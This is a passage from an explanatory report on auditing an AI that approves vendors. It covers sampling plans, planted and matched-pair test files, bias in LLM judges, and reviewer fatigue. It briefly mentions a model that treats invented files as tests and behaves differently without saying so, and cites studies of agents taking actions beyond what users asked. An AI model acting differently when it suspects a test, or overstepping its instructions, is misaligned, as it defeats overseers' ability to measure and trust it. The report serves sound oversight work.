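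The company can also look for disagreement by running the same AI several times on one file or giving the file to several models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested how well disagreement identifies errors. For one task, they trained 100 versions of a small language model to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. The versions were about equally accurate overall but disagreed on some pairs. A pair went to human review if the versions' average answer was close to 50–50 or if slight changes to the input shifted their answers.

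About 40% of the wrong answers escaped human review with a single version, 25% with three, and 15% with all 100. Ten versions did almost as well as 100. The improvement from one to three is encouraging for a company that can afford only a few models.

But this experiment required a lot of human review. The researchers chose a cut-off that could send people a share of cases up to 15 percentage points above the error rate, or about a third of all cases on this task. With 2,000 vendors and an error rate of 0.6%, the same rule would allow about 310 reviews. Some errors went undetected even with 100 versions, because models can give the same wrong answer.

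Errors that an AI repeats every time are especially hard to find by comparing its answers to the same question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four models trivia and science questions, then asked each question another 15 times. They scored how well differences between the answers separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between runs, and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that were the same every time.

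The four models are old and small by late 2026 standards. But in a wider comparison of nine models, errors that varied between runs were much rarer in larger models than in smaller ones, while errors that repeated were about as common. So the errors that remain in a better model may be the hardest to find by running it repeatedly.

Models that reason at length before answering may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a reasoning step, on five sets of maths, science and general questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so these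 results are not a reason to turn it off, but they do mean that agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

A vendor team that compares runs should compare the AI's intermediate answers as well as its final verdicts. There are often only two possible verdicts, approve or refuse, in which case two wrong verdicts on the same vendor always match. Intermediate answers, such as the class of data and the name of the company that stores it, can differ in more ways and may reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the verdict.

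Using different models should help more than running the same one again. Tan and colleagues took the questions that one model always got wrong in the same way. A larger model from another company consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. But if the AI's instructions never mention the company behind the product, a second model with the same instructions may not look for that company either, so it could still miss the reseller error.

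### Which edge cases to check first

Together, these criteria could easily flag more approvals than reviewers have time for. It may seem natural to start with the ones most likely to be wrong, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider what a review can achieve:

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

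They tested this on 720 prepared answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. Reviewers could check 20%, or 144 answers. Ranking by chance of error and ranking by review value both filled the list almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence contained a definite correction for only about 43 of the errors ranked by chance of error, compared with about 102 of those ranked by review value. As a result, ranking by chance of error left 88% of all wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by review value left 72%.

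This result depends heavily on the ease-of-correction scores, which the researchers set by hand. The advantage disappeared when they raised the inputs to those scores by 0.2. The review-value list also left more serious errors unreviewed. It included nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to fix from a table, but none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied.

For a vendor team, an expired certificate is like a wrong number: it is often easy to correct, because the vendor can send the new one. A reseller's certificate that doesn't cover the company running the product is more like an overstated finding, which is harder to correct. If the team started with the problems that are easiest to correct, it might never check the resellers.

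Ease of correction also matters less for vendors than for written answers. The company can suspend a vendor's access while it decides what to do, even if nobody can fix the vendor's security. Ranking cases by chance of error, likely harm and cost of review is therefore probably enough.

### Why some checks must stay random

Targeted checks find only the kinds of error that someone suspected. The 12 wrongly approved resellers might have complete documents and low impact scores, and the AI might approve them on every run. If reviewers used all 100 checks on edge cases, they could miss all 12 and conclude that the system was working well.

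Weighting also fails if some approvals have no chance of selection. Their weights would be the inverse of zero, which is undefined, and no other approvals can represent them. The PCAOB likewise requires that every item in the population have an opportunity to be selected.

One workable plan for 100 checks would be:

| Group | Approvals | Checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 60 | 20 | 3 |
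| Other edge cases | 240 | 30 | 8 |
| Everything else | 1,700 | 50 | 34 |

A reseller that is also an edge case counts only as a reseller, so each approval belongs to one group. Reviewers must choose at random within each group. If they picked the 30 strangest of the 240 edge cases, they might find more errors, but multiplying those errors by eight to estimate the total for all 240 would give too high a number.

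The 50 checks of "everything else" could reveal a problem that nobody suspected. If another 12 wrong approvals with a shared cause were among those 1,700 vendors, the checks would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one in a year. That chance is low, but targeted checks might have no chance of finding any.

Reviewers can also learn more from a single error in the random checks if they then check a small extra sample of similar vendors. If they found one wrongly approved reseller, checking ten more resellers would give them about a 90% chance of finding another.

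US tax audits are a large real-world example of targeted selection. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

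Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The targeted audits alone couldn't show whether a difference in unpaid tax explained this gap, because they provided no information about people the IRS hadn't audited.

The IRS also audits taxpayers randomly selected within groups for research. These research audits made up only about 2% of its audits for 2014. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 research audits from five years and simulated a system that always picked the claimants who had underreported the most tax. This system would have reversed the disparity, auditing 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others.

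The researchers attribute much of the disparity to the kind of error the IRS chose to look for. Its main program for selecting these claimants was automated and didn't use race, but it concentrated on people who had claimed too much in credits, often for a child who didn't qualify. The largest underreporters had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Changing this focus may have been harder because auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns.

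A vendor team could get into a similar position if it focused on expired certificates because they are quick to check. It would find many of them, which would seem to justify the focus, but it would learn nothing about resellers. Vendors with certain kinds of paperwork would also face more questions than others, whether or not they were riskier.

Choosing 2% of audits at random is enough for the IRS because that is still about 14,000 audits a year. A team that makes 100 checks would get only two random files at that rate, so it has to choose a much larger share at random.

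### Wrong refusals and tools nobody submitted

A sample of approvals cannot contain a wrong refusal. If the AI refused every vendor whose security documents are in Japanese, for example, reviewers could check every approval without noticing the bias.

The company therefore needs a separate sample of refusals, just as US states sample denied unemployment claims separately. It can divide the refusals into groups too, such as by the vendor's country or size, since a bias may affect only one kind of vendor. The company should report the rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, because the two errors do different kinds of harm.

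Escalations are easier to study because a person already decides each one. If the company records the AI's reason for escalating and the person's decision, it can count how often people approve the vendor without asking for anything more. A high share suggests that the AI escalates too much. The count is less reliable if reviewers see the AI's warning first, since the warning may lead them to reject a sound vendor.

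Employees may also not submit a tool for approval, perhaps because the AI refused their last request or because the tool is free. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a breach that began with such a tool. An employee had used a work Google account to sign up for an AI office product from Context.ai and given it broad permission to read company data. According to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, Context.ai had no contract with Vercel and didn't appear in any inventory of its third parties.

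Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to malware that infected Context.ai around February. The attackers used Context.ai's access tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems and exposed settings from a reportedly limited number of customers' projects. Vercel could have rechecked every vendor approval without finding Context.ai.

Financial auditors have a similar problem with missing records. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and needs to sample from a source that includes them. For example, an auditor who suspects that a company has left purchases out of its accounts can sample the payments it made later.

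For vendors, Forrester recommends using the logs of OAuth and single sign-on. OAuth lets an outside application into an account without the password, and single sign-on lets employees use one login for many services. Suppose these logs list 500 outside applications, of which 420 are on the company's list of approved vendors. The other 80 have never had a decision to audit. The team could review every one of the 80 that can read company data or act on an employee's behalf, and sample the rest. It could also look for approved tools that now have more access than the request form described.

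Even these two logs miss an employee who signs up for a tool with a personal email address and pastes in a customer list. Payment records might show the tool if the employee expenses it, but not if it is free.

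## Can invented and paired applications expose a bias?

A company that suspects a bias can test for it by writing a vendor application that contains the suspected problem, submitting it, and seeing what the AI decides. In the reseller example, reviewers needed about 680 random checks for a 95% chance of finding two wrong approvals. But that AI never looks for the company behind a reseller's product, so it would approve the first invented reseller whose hidden operator had no working safeguards.

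An invented application of this kind is a planted case. The tester created the defect and so knows the right answer, and nobody has to spend hours re-examining the vendor. A matched pair is two applications that are identical except for one feature, such as the vendor's country. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for a matched pair, because if the feature shouldn't matter and the two decisions differ, at least one of them is wrong.

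### How invented firms won government certification

GAO used invented applications to test a programme that resembles vendor approval, although people rather than AI reviewed them. The HUBZone programme gives small firms in economically distressed areas of the US an advantage in winning federal contracts. To be certified by the Small Business Administration (SBA), a firm must be owned and controlled by US citizens, have its principal office in one of these areas, and have at least 35% of its employees living in one.

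Kutz and Causseaux (2008), in *Hubzone Program*, describe how GAO investigators invented four firms, complete with fictitious employees. The SBA certified all four.

| Claimed principal office | What the SBA asked for | Time to certification |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual office, available 16 hours a month | Lease, proof of an employee's address, utility records, cancelled cheques | 3 weeks |
| Mailbox costing under $24 a month | Explanation of a discrepancy | 4 weeks |
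| Starbucks coffee shop | Nothing | 2 weeks |
| Mailbox costing under $10 a month | Explanation of a small discrepancy | Within 5 weeks |

The investigators forged the documents with ordinary software and equipment. They chose four addresses that were in HUBZones but would raise doubts in anyone who searched for them online, so each application tested whether the SBA checked addresses at all.

The SBA's inspector general had already reported in 2003 that controls were inadequate. But one senior SBA official told a member of Congress that he was "not aware of any fraud involved in the program", according to Government Executive's *Investigators detail mismanagement, fraud in SBA set-aside program* (2008). In February 2008 the head of the agency said it had "sufficient internal resources" to prevent fraud.

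The SBA approved all four invented applications, which shows that its checks were weak but not how many real firms were ineligible. GAO also investigated 17 real firms and found that 10 clearly didn't qualify. It had picked almost all of the 17 for their large HUBZone contracts in the Washington area, so that share can't be applied to the whole programme either. A wrong approval could also last a long time. The SBA was supposed to recertify every firm every three years, but GAO found that more than 4,600 firms that had been in the programme for at least three years had gone unmonitored.

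The SBA began to redesign its process. In March 2009 GAO made four recommendations, and the SBA agreed with three. Meanwhile, GAO repeated the test with four new firms. GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010) reports that the SBA certified three of them, whose supposed offices were the Alamo, a Texas city hall and a storage unit in Florida. The SBA repeatedly said it hadn't received documents that GAO had sent for the fourth firm, and the investigators gave up on that application.

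This time the SBA asked for far more paperwork, including tax returns, birth certificates, payroll records and bank statements. The investigators forged these documents too, and the invented firms were still certified. Certification took 7 to 14 months instead of 2 to 5 weeks, so honest applicants presumably waited longer as well.

SBA officials replied that nobody could reasonably expect them to detect forged documents, and that competitors might report a fraudulent firm that won a contract. GAO suggested searching for each address online and said site visits would have exposed the firms. The SBA said it had limited resources and mainly visited firms that had won large contracts.

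A vendor team could easily repeat the SBA's mistake by responding to a wrong approval with a longer questionnaire instead of an outside check. An AI can look up an address in seconds, and a planted application that lists a storage unit as the vendor's head office would show whether it does.

### Writing planted cases for an AI

Each planted case should contain one defect that a competent reviewer could find by taking a specific step. For example, a survey company could send a SOC 2 report for a different product. To test the tier assignment, another request could describe the data as anonymous but attach a questionnaire that asks for email addresses. The team also needs to submit some sound applications, because an AI that refused every vendor would catch every defect.

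The size of a defect also affects whether an AI catches it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and gave AI shopping agents some choices with only one right answer, such as otherwise identical products with one priced lower. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper product more than 63% of the time. It failed far less often when the discount was 10%. Newer models did better, but an AI that catches a glaring defect may still miss a small one, so a vendor team could test several sizes by submitting one certificate that expired two years ago, one that expired two months ago and one that expired two days ago.

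If the AI catches the same kind of defect in all 20 files where it was planted, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% on how often it misses that defect. To estimate the error rate for approvals, the company would also need to know how many real vendors have the defect, which planted cases can't show.

### Changing one feature at a time

A tester makes a matched pair by copying a vendor file and changing one feature. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI penalises clumsy English. It takes 100 files and writes a second version of each with the same facts but awkward grammar. The AI then decides all 200 applications separately.

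| | Clumsy version approved | Clumsy version not approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Polished version approved** | 80 | 10 |
| **Polished version not approved** | 2 | 8 |

The AI approved 90 polished files and 82 clumsy ones. In 88 pairs it made the same decision twice, so those pairs provide no evidence that it favours either version. McNemar's test uses only the 12 pairs in which the decision changed. If language quality made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is:

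2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 3.9%

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. A result this uneven would rarely happen by chance, so the company has fairly good evidence of a bias against clumsy English. If it had instead compared 100 polished files with 100 clumsy files from different vendors and found the same two approval rates, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would have been about 10%. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the two versions of each file differ only in their English.

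The test needs at least six changed decisions, all in the same direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. If clumsy English turned 5% of approvals into refusals and never did the reverse, 100 pairs of otherwise approvable files would produce six or more changes only about 38% of the time. With 200 pairs, this rises to about 94%. Using files near a threshold reduces the number of pairs needed, because a very strong file will probably pass in either version. But the share of those decisions that change will overstate the effect on vendors in general.

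### When a different decision is justified

Some differences between vendors should change the decision. For example, paying a sanctioned vendor may be illegal, however good its security is. The company therefore has to decide before the test which differences its policy allows to affect approval.

| Feature changed | A different decision may be justified if | It isn't justified if |
|---|---|---|
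| Country | Sanctions or data-transfer rules treat the two countries differently | The company's policy treats them alike |
| Company size | The business depends on the service and a small vendor might fail | The team could replace the tool in a day |
| Company age | The new vendor lacks a record that the policy requires | Both files contain the same evidence |
| Brand recognition | There is better outside evidence about the known brand | Only the name differs |
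| Language quality | The reader can't tell what the vendor does | The meaning is equally clear |

A few pairs that should produce different decisions are worth including. If the AI approves both a sanctioned vendor and its unsanctioned twin, it may be ignoring the vendor's country, which would make its equal treatment of other countries less reassuring.

Changing one feature can also make a file contradict itself. A company founded last month can't have a SOC 2 report covering the past year, so an AI may reject its application because of the contradiction, not the company's age. The tester could instead compare a company founded two years ago with one founded 20 years ago.

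### Experiments on AI buyers and judges

In most of the relevant experiments, an AI chooses a product or scores a document rather than approving one vendor at a time. But they show that changing only a name can affect a model's judgement.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 AI models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They first identified the websites each model tended to favour or avoid. Then they paired items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the displayed sources without changing the titles or descriptions. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first item couldn't explain the result. The table shows how much more often the models chose an item when it carried the name of a favoured site.

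| Task | Smallest increase among the 12 models | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 percentage points | 64.7 |
| Hotels | 2.5 | 24.1 |
| Academic papers | 8.8 | 21.4 |

In ordinary searches, a model's preference for certain sites could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

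Missing information made the preference stronger. When a request involved price but the product descriptions left it out, some models assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions reduced the favoured shop's share of choices by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. If a vendor's file has no information about encryption, an AI reviewer might similarly assume that a famous company encrypts its data, which would put an equally secure but unknown company at a disadvantage.

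Research on academic reviewing also supports this. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, in which language models rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of prominent male authors and elite institutions than when they carried no names. A flattering label alone may also be enough to raise a score. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers relabelled a poor cyber-defence strategy as the "optimal defender", and AI judges often scored it as high as, or higher than, the strategy that really was best.

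Several experiments have tested for bias by country. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked more than 2,000 questions on 10 topics and found that GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American entities. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,909 questions in English and found that Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of their answers about them, compared with 31.2% for international models. Neither result proves unfair judgement, because the brands may differ in quality and the models may know more about some than others. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It changed only the stated source of each statement and found a bias against Chinese sources.

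Simple instructions may not remove such a bias. Song and colleagues told five models that a product's source had no relation to its price, and the preference changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues found that telling a shopping agent to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. In the same study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. A vendor team should therefore rerun its matched pairs after changing the instructions or the model.

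A bias can also vary from file to file and mostly cancel out in the average. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current models to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Gemini 4 Argon scored one document 0.24 points higher when the filename indicated that it came from "Chen" instead of "Sergey", but scored a different document 0.35 points lower. The average difference over all four was 0.05 points.

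McNemar's test could miss the same pattern in vendor decisions. If a small company's name helped it in six pairs and hurt it in six others, the test would find no overall bias, although the name might have changed 12 decisions. The team should read the files in which the decision changed and look for something they share, such as product type. It also needs to check whether the AI would have changed its decision on an identical file.

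### Running the same file many times

Compliance Week's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference on third-party risk warned about both randomness and bias in AI. A tester using matched pairs can mistake randomness for bias. Suppose an AI approves a type of file 90% of the time. If a tester submits two identical copies, the decisions will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In 100 matched pairs, about 18 would therefore get different decisions even if the altered feature had no effect. About nine would differ in each direction, so McNemar's test would usually not detect a bias, but a tester who only counted the differences would wrongly report one.

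Running each version several times separates the two problems. These are some possible results for one pair of files:

| Polished version approved | Clumsy version approved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs | Stable, no sign of bias |
| 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | Unstable, no sign of bias |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Stable and biased |
| 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Unstable and biased |

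An unstable AI is a problem even without bias, because approval then depends partly on luck, and a requester can resubmit a refused application until it passes.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that some models were much more consistent than others when repeatedly scoring written explanations of the risk posed by different types of merchant. In Popov's experiment, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for the same document and filename were within about 0.3 points of their average. Claude Sonnet 5.5's range was wider, from 0.52 points below the average to 0.72 above.

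A consistent AI can still be wrong every time. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, came closer to vendor review than the shopping experiments. They invented a business partner and wrote its answers to 18 security questions, most reassuring but some admitting weaknesses. Five models from 2025 each rated the risk from 0 to 10 five times, in separate conversations. Each model's ratings varied little between runs, but the models consistently rated the risk lower than 50 people who worked in security or IT. The experiment used only one invented company. It also had no agreed right answer, so the people may have been too strict.

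Once a team knows roughly how stable its AI is, it usually learns more from new files than from further runs of the same ones. In his first study, Popov ran each combination of document and filename 152 times, which measured tiny effects precisely but only for four documents. His second study used 90 documents and ran each combination 12 times. The studies cost about $36 and $48 and produced some 37,000 scores in total. A full vendor review with web searches would cost more per run, but probably still far less than the $150 of staff time assumed earlier for one human check.

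### Keeping the tests realistic and contained

Invented files can look artificial. Real vendors send badly scanned certificates, outdated policies and answers that miss the question, while a file written by an AI may be tidy throughout. A model might identify such a file as a test and examine it more carefully than a real one. The team can make this less likely by changing the names and details in old vendor files. It can also search the AI's written reasoning for remarks that a company seems fictional, although a model may treat a file as a test without mentioning it there.

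Web search is a bigger difficulty, because an AI that looks up an invented survey company will find nothing and may refuse it for that reason alone. If the tester swaps a famous name for an unknown one, the search results will change too, so the two applications no longer differ only in name. One solution is to give the AI the same stored search results for both versions, with only the name changed. This tests how the AI judges evidence, but not how well it finds it.

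Test files should also reach the AI the same way real ones do. When Popov sent one document to Claude Sonnet 5.5 as part of the request, adding Claude's name to the filename raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a different software setup, the two scores were nearly identical, at 5.57 and 5.58. When Popov uploaded the document as a file, adding the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A vendor team that tests by pasting text into a chat window may therefore find a bias that its real system doesn't have, or miss one that it has.

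Even realistic pairs, like targeted checks of real approvals, reveal only the problems someone thought to look for. Testing many features helps, but also produces false alarms. With five harmless features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 23%, so the team should confirm a surprising result on new files before changing the system.

Finally, an approved test vendor must not be able to receive money. The SBA told one of GAO's invented firms by letter that it was eligible for HUBZone contracts. In a company's purchasing system, a colleague could place an order with a test vendor, or a dishonest employee could submit an invoice in its name. The safest arrangement is a separate copy of the approval system, with the same model and instructions but no connection to purchasing or payments.

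If a test has to go through the live system, someone outside the approval team should keep a list of the test vendors, block orders and payments to them before submitting the files, and remove them afterwards. The company should also leave the test vendors out of its audit figures. If 20 of 2,000 real approvals were wrong, including 20 wrongly approved test vendors would nearly double the apparent error rate.

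## How reliable are the people who do the checking?

The result of a spot check depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong approvals they see (a sensitivity of 0.6), but nobody appears to have published a measured figure for vendor reviews. Research in medicine, visual search and software suggests that the true figure could be lower, because people tend to accept a machine's answer, miss rare things, and read less carefully after many routine approvals.

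### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), older research in settings such as aviation found that people overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Similarly, a vendor reviewer might not look for the company behind a reseller's product because the AI never mentioned one, or might accept the AI's statement that a Type 1 report is a Type 2.

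In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The important cases for an audit are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, since physicians may also have been less confident on some of the questions with convincing sources.

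Citations are still useful. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a quotation can support the AI's statement and still describe the wrong company's security, for example if it comes from a reseller's certificate.

Training people to use AI may not stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the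 physicians would have done alone.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to a vendor spot check. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to compare emissions figures with tables in company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors that changed digits and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count.

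Everyone in that experiment saw a suggested answer, so the misses reflect the task's difficulty as well as any automation bias. A vendor reviewer might similarly notice a wrong expiry date much more often than a certificate that covers the wrong company.

Professional reviewers may do better than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Its evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks resembling their real work. The physicians in the two medical experiments were also experts, although no patient depended on their answers.

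### Missing errors because they are rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

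*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but don't become worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the published one, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

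A particular type of target can be much rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 1% of a company's approvals are wrong and the errors are split evenly among ten causes, each cause accounts for about 0.1% of the files.

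These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to vendor reviews, because vendor reviewers have far more time than people searching images, who often decide within seconds. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses in image searches were hasty responses that people could catch if they had a chance to correct them.

The effect seems to extend to some reading tasks. In one experiment, people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks, and an attack was most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Handling an email is still quicker than reading an audit report.

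Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Vendor reviewers rarely find out, so the effect on them may be weaker. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder examples as what they are looking for. A reviewer who hasn't seen a wrong approval for months might begin to reject vendors for trivial faults, so a company needs to measure false alarms as well as misses.

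### Approving by habit

AI agents that write software often ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests.

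Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

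Vendor reviewers may do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had no particular reason to expect an attack. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace these requests with an automated check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so rarity as well as fatigue could have contributed to the fall from 17% to 5%.

People can approve many bad requests even in a short session where such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on each action approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or 40%. Excessive actions were too common for their rarity to explain this, so participants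 may not have recognised them as excessive, or may not have minded.

Some requests are also too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Companies should therefore be wary of taking a long run of agreement between reviewers and the AI as evidence that the AI is reliable.

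### What a reviewer can find in a summary

Most of Mercari's reviewers read only the AI's summary unless something in it worried them. From the summary alone, a reviewer can tell whether the verdict follows from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are true or whether an important one is missing.

| Error | In the AI's summary | In the vendor's documents | Outside the file |
|---|---|---|---|
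| The AI reports a serious weakness but approves anyway | Visible | Visible | No need to look |
| The AI mistakes a Type 1 report for a Type 2 | Hidden | Visible | No need to look |
| The AI never looks for the company behind a reseller's product | Hidden | Visible if the privacy policy names it | Often visible |
| The requester describes the data wrongly | Usually hidden | Sometimes visible | Visible if the reviewer asks the team |
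| The vendor sends a forged audit report | Hidden | Usually hidden | Visible if the reviewer asks the audit firm |

Suppose 20 of the company's 2,000 approvals a year are wrong, and the summaries of only two of those 20 contain a visible contradiction. A reviewer who reads only the summaries then has a sensitivity of at most 10%, however attentive they are. Checking 100 approvals this way would have about a 10% chance of finding an error, compared with 64% if the reviewers recognised every error.

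### How good were vendor reviews before AI?

The AI's error rate should be compared with how people perform in practice, but no published study appears to have given the same vendor files to several assessors and measured how often they agreed. The closest evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench*, in which three legal experts judged documents about AI systems and did not always agree.

There is more evidence on how much professionals trust the questionnaires they use. RiskRecon, which sells security ratings of vendors, surveyed 154 third-party risk professionals with the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. About 79% of their companies had a vendor-risk programme, and 84% of those programmes used questionnaires. At 81% of companies, at least three quarters of vendors claimed perfect compliance with the security requirements, but only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors met them.

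The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) says that vendors' answers to security questionnaires are hard to verify, so buyers have to take vendors at their word. The answers also describe only one moment and may be out of date by the time the buyer starts using the vendor.

Breach records don't show how good the reviews were either. In Cyentia Institute's *State of 3rd Party Risk 2020*, 9% of respondents reported a breach through a vendor in the previous two years, but another 30% declined to answer. The institute guessed the true figure was between 10% and 25%. More recently, ProcessUnity found that 53% of companies believed their vendor assessments were effective, but only 49% measured whether they were.

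A company can measure its own reviewers' agreement by having two of them decide the same old files separately. The raw percentage can look better than it is. Suppose each reviewer approves 95 of 100 vendors, and they agree on 94. Two people who approved 95% of vendors at random would agree about 90.5% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Of the eight vendors that at least one reviewer refused, both reviewers refused only two. If the company ran its AI on the same files, it could see whether the AI disagreed with the reviewers more than they disagreed with each other.

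### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

A reviewer can open the request form and source documents and record a decision before seeing the AI's decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer isn't enough if they can later change their decision without leaving a record. Chanda's physicians all answered before they saw the AI's advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have missed those 17 AI errors. A vendor team should therefore record the first decision and send any disagreement with the AI to a third person.

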